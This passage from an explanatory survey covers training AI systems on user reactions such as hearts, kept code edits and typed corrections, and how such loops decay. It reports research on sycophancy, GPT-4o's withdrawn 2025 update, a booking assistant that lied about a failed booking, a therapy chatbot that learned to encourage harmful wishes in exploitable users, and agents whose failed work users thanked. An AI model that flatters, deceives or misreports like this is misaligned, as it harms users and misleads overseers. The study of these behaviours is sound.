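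But Cursor's examples don't support the argument very well. Cursor caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, so it was watching a number outside the reward. Users may well have noticed the broken tool calls, but their displeasure couldn't lower the reward while Cursor was discarding those examples. The company adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but it is unclear whether the reward does capture what users want.

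Users can expose a hack only if they notice and dislike it, and their dislike reaches the people or software that can act on it. Meta's users noticed the farewells but liked them, and responded with hearts. In the simulated booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the user never saw that the tool had failed. With code, users notice many flaws and miss many others. They complain immediately about a program that won't run, but code with a security hole can stay in a codebase for years and count as an edit that survived.

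### Training on the code people keep

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion gives the model a score but doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets this information from the finished code in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what is written between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, and uses the result as the right answer. A second model cuts this down to the piece the programmer needed at the moment of the suggestion, and further checks remove broken code, passwords and malicious patterns.

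Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions from a model trained only on ordinary data, and 35.7% after five months of refinements to the system. Among users outside Tencent, acceptance rose from 25.0% with the old model to 37.6% with the new one. The five-month comparison had no parallel control group, so other changes may have contributed. But the rise among outside users makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

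Dong and colleagues also report that the share of all code that the assistant wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside. This share is a necessary check on the acceptance rate, because a model that had only made fewer suggestions would have written less of the code. During development, too many training examples that taught the model to suggest nothing made it overly cautious, so for a set of 50,000 examples the team settled on one such example for every ten that contained code.

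The method assumes that programmers will correct their code because they are responsible for it. This is more plausible for professionals at work than for almost any other group of users, and it makes finished code a better training signal than a heart reaction. But people under deadline also keep quick fixes they mean to replace. Dong and colleagues concede that the final code may be a "compromise", and that this matters more as the model improves. Once the assistant writes better code than a hurried programmer would, training it to copy the programmer makes it worse.

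Cursor's records have also gone into larger models. Cursor reports that it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of data showing how people work with code and software tools. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor has been called Grok Build since November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

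### Learning from the next message

In a chat there is no finished code to compare with, but users often type what was wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a method that lowers the probability of the words that a complaint counts against, and it needs no ratings or reward model. They call it self-distillation because the model's predictions with the complaint in its context are the training target for the same model without it.

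For each word of the original answer they calculate

*A* = log [ *p*(word | conversation, follow-up) ÷ *p*(word | conversation) ]

Suppose that after "YES," the model gave the word "water" a probability of 0.5, and that once it has seen the user complain about wanting only YES or NO, the probability is 0.05. Then *A* is the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, and training makes "water" less likely in that position. A word that becomes more likely after the complaint has a positive *A*, and training reinforces it. Over a whole answer, this is equivalent on average to minimising

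sum over positions of KL( *p*(next word | conversation) ‖ *p*(next word | conversation, follow-up) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second set stays fixed during each update, so the model's first answer moves towards what it would have written with hindsight.

This gives much finer guidance than a heart, which is one signal for a whole message. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, the method marked down "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" and left most other words alone. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero everywhere, so the model learned almost nothing from the unrelated request.

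The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of conversations picked at random.

| Test | Before | After feedback-rich chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
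| Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent, and most developers already have this kind of training data. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on general requests (from 37.9 to 46.1) but did worse on hard maths and coding prompts (from 9.0 to 7.8). Training it instead to imitate the answers in the conversations lowered its score on general requests to 18.9. Those answers came from older ChatGPT models and had often displeased users, so the useful part of the log was the users' replies.

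Those older answers are also off-policy, so the researchers had to use an approximation of their method to learn from them. They tested the live version only on simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When that user's taste flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which also trained on stored conversations, predicts that a continually updated live model would gain much more. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that lets personal agents learn from repeated questions and corrections while people use them. The approach may work less well with feedback that doesn't come from people. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest improvements when agents learned this way from their environment's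 responses.

Self-distillation can't learn from a conversation if the user doesn't reply, which made about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the selected dataset useless for training. It also depends on the user being right. If a user wrongly insists that an answer is false and the model gives way, the model's answer in hindsight is worse than its first, and training reinforces the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

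### Deciding which corrections to learn

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* describes a version of self-distillation meant to keep one user's taste from changing the model for everyone. It splits each message into parts and checks whether every fully satisfactory answer to the original request would have the property that a part asks for. If so, the part is a fix, such as a factual correction or a length limit that the original request implied, and the model learns it as default behaviour. If a good answer could lack the property, the part is a preference, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. A separate add-on to the model learns when preferences apply and suggests a revision where one seems to be missing. The system learns nothing from parts that are ambiguous or belong to a new request, such as a sudden request for a poem.

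The user-logs system built by Wang and colleagues sorts whole groups of conversations into those it trains on directly and those it leaves to a critic, and the results suggest that much of the gain depends on this sorting. On tasks with a short prompt and a long answer, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 before training and 77.1 with the full system. Preference tuning on the same data without sorting lowered the score to 70.4, and training the model to imitate the improved answers lowered it to 70.0. With the researchers' system minus the grouping, the model scored 71.0, also worse than with no training. Both of the simpler methods did help this model on tasks with short answers, so unsorted feedback isn't always harmful, but a developer couldn't rely on it to improve a model.

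Another model, phi-4, raised its score from 46.5 to 52.6 on tasks with long prompts and short answers, while plain preference tuning cut it to 32.6. The full system takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer on average, because for some requests the model has to write a draft, get the critic's comments and revise it.

Simulated users supplied the feedback in those tests. Wang and colleagues also tested their system on real conversations, where it again beat the alternatives, but a reward model trained to predict users' satisfaction did the judging. These results therefore estimate what users would like, whereas Meta, Cursor and Tencent measured what users did. The estimates also cover only one or two rounds of training. A loop that runs for months may behave differently, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when learning from feedback on the job gives way to decay.

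### A feeling, a kept edit, a correction

Suppose an assistant writes a short program that adds up a company's expenses but counts refunds as spending, and nobody notices. The user might give the answer a heart because it was friendly and arrived in seconds, and might keep the code because it runs and produces a believable total. The user also wouldn't correct the error, having not noticed it. All three signals would count in favour of the faulty program until someone checked the accounts.

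If a program the model wrote crashes, the user's reactions differ in how much the model can learn from them. A missing heart means almost nothing, since 999 messages in a thousand don't get one anyway. If the user repairs the code, the model can learn from the repaired version what to write next time. If the user types "it fails when a cell is empty", the model learns what the fault is but has to work out the repair. The code a user keeps provides the most complete information of the three, but it exists only where people finish the work themselves. A typed correction can be about anything, from a wrong date to a patronising tone, but only if the user bothers to write it.

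A heart records how someone felt on reading a message, so developers can reasonably use it to choose between two answers that are equally accurate and safe, but it can't show that they are. Thumbs ratings have the same limit, and OpenAI had used them in training the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Cursor can rely on whether programmers accept or reject suggestions to decide when Tab should interrupt them, because they are the best judges of that and a wrong guess wastes only a second. But checking whether the accepted code is secure requires a test that doesn't depend on the programmer noticing a flaw.

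Timing also limits these signals. Hearts and corrections usually arrive within minutes, and Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a finished result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It will also cover more work that the user didn't watch, and an error in the expenses program could easily go unreported until the end of the financial year.

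## Why learning from reactions can help and then degrade a model

Most of the gains described so far came from a few rounds of training. If training continues, each updated model produces the attempts that the next update learns from, so a mistake in one round can carry over into all the later ones. Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) tests this with 127 simulated runs of up to a year, in which small models worked by day and trained at night. Many improved within a week, then lost most of their gains.

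### Work by day, train by night

Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. An agent built on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model small enough for a phone, got 30 shopping requests a day. For each request, it searched and browsed until it bought something or reached 15 steps. A simulated shopper then reacted, and a judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. Overnight, the system trained on the accepted attempts and some recent earlier ones, updating only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original model. The next morning's exam scored the agent from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched 50 requests that the model never trained on.

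The first experiment compared four judges. One knew the true outcome, which a deployed system normally wouldn't. Another followed a fixed rule that accepted explicit praise and ignored silence. The other two were the model itself reviewing its own attempt, one with the shopper's words and one without. All the runs started at a score of about 13.

| Judge | Average on day 7 | Average on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
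| True outcome | 62 | 63 |
| Shopper's stated verdict | – | 42 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the shopper's words | 45 | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

Scores fell in the second week in all nine self-judging runs that finished. Kongsilp ran the model that also received the shopper's reactions five more times, for a year each. The average score across those runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. A single year-long run given the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

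The obvious explanation for the decline in the self-judging runs is that between 17% and 47% of their lessons were failures. Another difference may also have contributed: these runs retried failed attempts and trained on the resulting pairs, while the true-outcome runs did not.

The exam also mainly measured whether the model completed a purchase, which is narrower than good shopping. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of the exam tasks, and its purchases scored 67 on average. After two weeks of training with the true outcome, it bought something on 99%, and its purchases scored 63. The overall score therefore rose from about 13 (0.19 × 67) to about 62 (0.99 × 63), entirely because the model completed more purchases. The runs that collapsed completed a purchase on only 4% of tasks. A subtler skill than pressing "Buy Now" might improve and decay differently.

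### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp also built a judge, a second small model that was given the shopper's reaction but not the purchase. It stayed frozen during each run, so the nightly training couldn't change how it judged. The first version worked fairly well with a shopper who reacted plainly. Four of its five runs were between 34 and 59 on day 14.

The next shopper behaved more like a person and sometimes gave up politely. In one case the shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader gave this the top score, so the model trained on that failed attempt that night. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

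The simulated shopper's rules help explain why the three runs did not recover. When the model bought nothing, the shopper gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. Once the model had stopped buying, it could no longer get real praise, and almost the only reactions that could be mistaken for approval were polite goodbyes. Failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of what the model learned from in these runs.

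The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the true-outcome runs. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp built this version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included a goodbye almost identical to the loafer shopper's. The improvement therefore shows that the repair worked on a known fault, but it is weaker evidence of how well the reader would understand real people.

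The four good runs then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, while the true-outcome runs learned from about 20. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and doubts that the scarcity of lessons alone explains the decline, because runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains to day 14. But the four good runs were also doing well on day 14, so that comparison doesn't rule scarcity out.

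Repetition is another possible cause. The nightly training set had room for roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, a lesson drops out after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for three weeks or more. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what its data can teach, further training is like having the model copy itself, which gradually limits what it can express. Restricting a true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would show whether the number of lessons matters.

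### What the correlation of −0.81 means

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. The correlation would be −1 if sorting the runs from lowest to highest share of failures also sorted them exactly from highest to lowest score, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

The figure overstates how much damage the failures did. The true-outcome runs all had no failures and high scores. Without them the correlation is −0.61, and among the self-judging runs alone it is weak. The correlation is also partly circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures, which then make up more of its later lessons whatever caused the collapse.

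The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could make up most of the training. Kongsilp also tried waiting for five lessons to accumulate and giving long attempts no extra weight, but two of five runs still collapsed.

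### When the customer can't see the outcome

Kongsilp next used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer never sees the database, whereas the shopper could see what the model had bought. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and the third reader judged their reactions. The models practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and the exams also included telecom tasks that they never practised.

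One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The reader gave this the top score with 99% confidence. It correctly judged that the customer was satisfied, but the customer was wrong about the flights. Across all the runs, 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. In one run, the agent had completed 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so picking conversations at random would have worked about as well.

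The larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, got much worse when it learned from these reactions. Its exam results, as the percentage of tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, were:

| Tasks | Learning from the true outcome | Learning from customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28 → 35 | 25 → 2 |
| Retail (practised) | 11 → 6 | 11 → 3 |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32 → 10 | 33 → 8 |
| All | 23 → 13 | 23 → 4 |

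The overall score fell even when every lesson was correct. About 72% of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, and it seems to have lost other skills while training on them. With three runs in each group, small exams and no untrained comparison, the overall gap between 13% and 4% could be due to chance. The airline result is clearer, since all three true-outcome runs ended at 35%, while the three that learned from reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%.

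Other evidence suggests that thanked failures also occur with larger models. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 τ²-bench conversations with agents built on much larger models. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying, and 57.5% of those had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate of the whole sample. Their satisfaction ratings were therefore no help in identifying successes. A judge model that could see the task and the agent's actions did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, in a pool with a 40% failure rate.

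*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of seeing the outcome more directly, with nine recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents did things like order food or send emails on copies of real websites. After the agent reported back, simulated users thought that 56% of 800 failed tasks were done. After they saw what had changed on the site, this fell to 27%. Both figures overstate the rate of mistaken approval, because in some of the tasks counted as failures the agent had correctly stopped at a draft, as the user had asked.

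Real customers may also be harder to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in an earlier version of the benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the people did. So 80% is probably too high for a real service, though real customers can't see the database either.

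Satisfaction is a much better guide to success where users can check the work. For one coding agent in *TOM-SWE* (2025), satisfaction and success correlated at 0.74. Some users still gave high ratings to failed attempts, but a manual check of 44 such cases found that the users were rewarding careful work and that the agent had not misled them about the result.

### Whether larger models avoid the decline

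A larger model might judge its own work better, but its training can still go wrong even if every judgment is correct. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 on programming problems, using an automatic grader that marked each program right or wrong. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. That was a single run, but the same pattern recurred in several runs that used shorter bursts of training. Stopping each burst near its peak and continuing from the best checkpoint raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%.

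Lin used reinforcement learning, whereas Kongsilp's models mainly imitated accepted attempts. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) tested imitation with another 7-billion-parameter model, which had to delete unneeded files without damaging anything important. They trained it only on attempts that had passed an automatic check. With ordinary fine-tuning, the runs ended between rounds 6 and 8 because the model no longer succeeded often enough to provide training data for the next round. They trained a new adapter on the same original model in every round, so the decline could only have passed from one round to the next through the data.

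A different training method prevented this. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model most where an example contains a word the model thought unlikely. If *p* is the probability the model gave that word, the push towards it is proportional to

1 − *p* in ordinary fine-tuning, and *p*(1 − *p*) in the weighted version.

For a word with a probability of 0.1, the weighting cuts the push from 0.9 to 0.09, so a few odd examples change the model less. Ng and Dodgson combined this with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. By round 6, the success rate was 3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 3% with the penalty alone, 22% with the weighting alone and 62% with both. The combined method completed all ten rounds and reached 92%. When they applied it to the data from the weighting-only runs, success rose from 22% to 67%, so those examples were still useful. The experiment covers only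 one kind of task, but it suggests that the training method, as well as the judge, may have caused some of the decay in Kongsilp's runs.

Some evidence suggests that learning from reactions need not degrade a model. The models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real conversations improved with little loss elsewhere, but this was a single training run on stored data. Cursor has repeatedly retrained its coding agent, but it runs automatic tests before each release. Neither case shows what would happen to a large model that trained on reactions every night for months with nobody checking it.

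### Learning only part of the feedback

A system can also be more selective about what it learns from each message. The method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, from August 2026, separates corrections from preferences, and also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. On a benchmark of simulated feedback, it raised the average score from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. Self-distillation without this separation scored 49.6 and 48.7, so for the larger model it was worse than no training.

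The sorting accounts for much of the gain. Training Ministral3-14B to treat preferences as default behaviour lowered its score from 53.2 to 51.1. The part of the system that applies preferences also needs examples of answers it should leave unchanged. Without them, the model followed every instruction on 58% of prompts in a separate test, down from 70%.

This approach should be less vulnerable to polite thanks, because "thank you so much for trying" contains no correction to learn. It still wouldn't detect that the flights hadn't been cancelled. Real feedback is also harder to use than simulated feedback. A model that checked the training data rated the feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of those from real users. The researchers tested only two rounds of updates, and scores were still rising after the second, so the method hasn't been tested over the kind of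 long run in which Kongsilp's models degraded.

### When a reaction can become a lesson

These experiments support training on users' reactions only if the user can see the outcome and the system keeps failures out of the lessons. The loafer shopper knew that the model had bought nothing, but the reader mistook politeness for approval. The airline customer sincerely approved without knowing what had happened to the flights. Even when both conditions hold, lessons that are scarce or mostly about one skill can make the model worse, so a developer also needs to keep testing the skills that users haven't used recently.

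Developers can sometimes make the outcome visible. An agent can show the user what it changed, as in Li and colleagues' test. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, although this takes longer and behaviour can mislead too. For the cancelled flights, the airline could check its database before letting the model learn from the conversation. The customer's thanks would then be evidence only of how well the agent had handled the conversation.

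## When users reward answers that harm them

Users sometimes read and understand an answer that is bad for them and still approve of it. A chatbot may tell someone that a family quarrel was entirely the other side's fault, or that the neighbours really are spying on them. Unlike the airline customer who wrote "C'est parfait" about something that hadn't happened, these users can see what they are approving, so checking a database won't catch the problem. This is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The best-known case is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

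### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

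Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and put their savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

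flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* passes 0.375. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but both together bring *w* to 0.4 and training begins to favour flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and the offline results generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch checked mainly for harm done by malicious users. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, includes the line "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them", which Fortune quoted during the rollback.

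The A/B test went well too. A New York Times investigation, which the Khaleej Times carried as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that their concerns were more about tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. On either account, OpenAI put good metrics ahead of an unfavourable expert opinion.

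The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account in May, the company promised to change its release process so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish the known limitations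 of even small updates.

These promises address the April decision quite precisely but offer much less guidance on how far user feedback should shape a model.

### Years of side-by-side choices

The thumbs reward was new in April, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences. The Wall Street Journal described this in December 2025 in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

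Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one. The approach also increased the number of daily ChatGPT users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

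Winning more comparisons without doing better on any test should have prompted questions. The tests may miss something people rightly value, such as clear and friendly writing, or people may be rewarding flattery. Both were probably true of GPT-4o, and a win rate can't distinguish between them. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular.

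Restoring the previous version therefore undid only the latest step. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI went back to also had problems with sycophancy.

By then some people had become delusional or manic after long periods talking to GPT-4o, and some believed they were talking to God or to a conscious machine. Families of users who became delusional or took their own lives have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. The company said in October 2025 that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, many of whom would have been ill anyway, so that figure doesn't measure harm done by the chatbot. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far AI causes these states, but some doctors think a chatbot that agrees with everything can make them worse.

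### How training finds the users who can be exploited

Williams and colleagues studied the mechanism in 2024, before the April update. Their training loop resembles how a developer would train a model on thumbs ratings. Simulated users talk to the current model and rate it up or down. The model then trains on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, using a form of preference tuning that doesn't need pairs of answers. The cycle repeats until satisfaction stops rising.

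This loop produced both the booking assistant that lied about a failed booking and the therapy-style chatbot that encouraged harmful wishes. Williams and colleagues also used two other settings. In one, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later messages more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic. In the other, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been trained for safety and initially behaved well in almost every setting. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, including in models up to three times as large.

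An example, again with invented figures, shows why the therapy chatbot learned to single out the 2% of users who were easily led. Suppose the other 98% approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10%. The easily led users approve of sensible advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90%.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 79.0% |
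| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80.2% |

A model gets the highest approval by encouraging only the 2% of users who are exploitable. A developer might expect training to remove the behaviour, because encouraging everyone would sharply lower ratings. But an A/B test would show a small improvement, and nearly everyone who tried the new version would find it sensible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity wouldn't help much either, since the model trained with 2% of users exploitable scored about the same on them as it had before training.

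Neither remedy the researchers tried worked reliably. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so the model would have looked safer to a developer than it was.

The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter will struggle to catch this because an honest assistant might also mention the weather. In the therapy setting, the filter could recognise the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the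 borderline ones that got through.

Because the experiment used simulated users, it supports only a conditional claim. If some people approve of harmful answers, and the model can identify them from what they write, repeated training on approval can teach it to exploit them. Two large studies published in 2026 examined whether real people do approve of such answers.

### Being told you are right

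In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the cases where they took a clear position, and the models did so much more often. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These rates exclude the majority of answers, which didn't explicitly take a side.

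The most quoted result comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the writer was at fault, but the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time. Random guessing would have produced about the same result, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly. It does show that people who have behaved badly can easily get a chatbot to tell them they haven't.

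The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

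| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People who got the flattering reply felt more justified, were less inclined to apologise, and preferred the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

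The experiments had no neutral condition, however. The live chatbots were both versions of GPT-4o, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may come from the second chatbot making people feel guiltier than they should. No outsider had judged the live conflicts either, so some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been right.

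The preference for flattery was also smaller than the headlines suggested. In the live chat, flattery raised quality ratings by about 9%, which implies that people gave the critical chatbot roughly 5 out of 7, even though it was instructed to condemn them. Many people evidently tolerate criticism, but training can amplify even a small preference for flattery.

Two other results concern things a developer could change. A warm, informal tone made no measurable difference to whether people thought they were right, so a chatbot can be friendly without being sycophantic. Labelling the reply as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

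### Approval and regret in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the company's tool Clio to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered by a conversation if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

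Researchers can seldom tell what someone values from a transcript, so the study mostly counted conversations with the potential for this kind of harm. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's story of persecution, call their partner a narcissist, or write messages for them to send word for word. A Claude model rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

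Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development, which was by far the most common use. A developer who looks only at average ratings will therefore learn mostly how well the model serves programmers.

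Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment and across all subjects.

Conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average when the transcript showed that users had acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent messages the chatbot drafted for them, then came back saying that the words hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. The method partly explains the low ratings, since the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's regret. Even so, ratings tended to be good in conversations with the potential for this harm and bad in those with signs that it had happened. A system trained on users' first reactions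 would learn to write more of the messages they later regret.

By contrast, conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average. Some of these users went on to end relationships or confront the people they suspected. Most kept believing, so waiting for them to show regret would not have caught these cases.

The ratings are limited evidence because each covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a well-written message for an ex-partner may just be approving of the writing. The share of rated conversations that were troubling also rose during the year, but the researchers can't say why. As models improved, people may have had fewer plain errors to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those they rated.

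Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, of the kind Anthropic uses to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers imitates stronger training. If the preference model gave disempowering answers higher scores, the selected answers would have become steadily more disempowering as the number of answers grew, but they stayed about the same.

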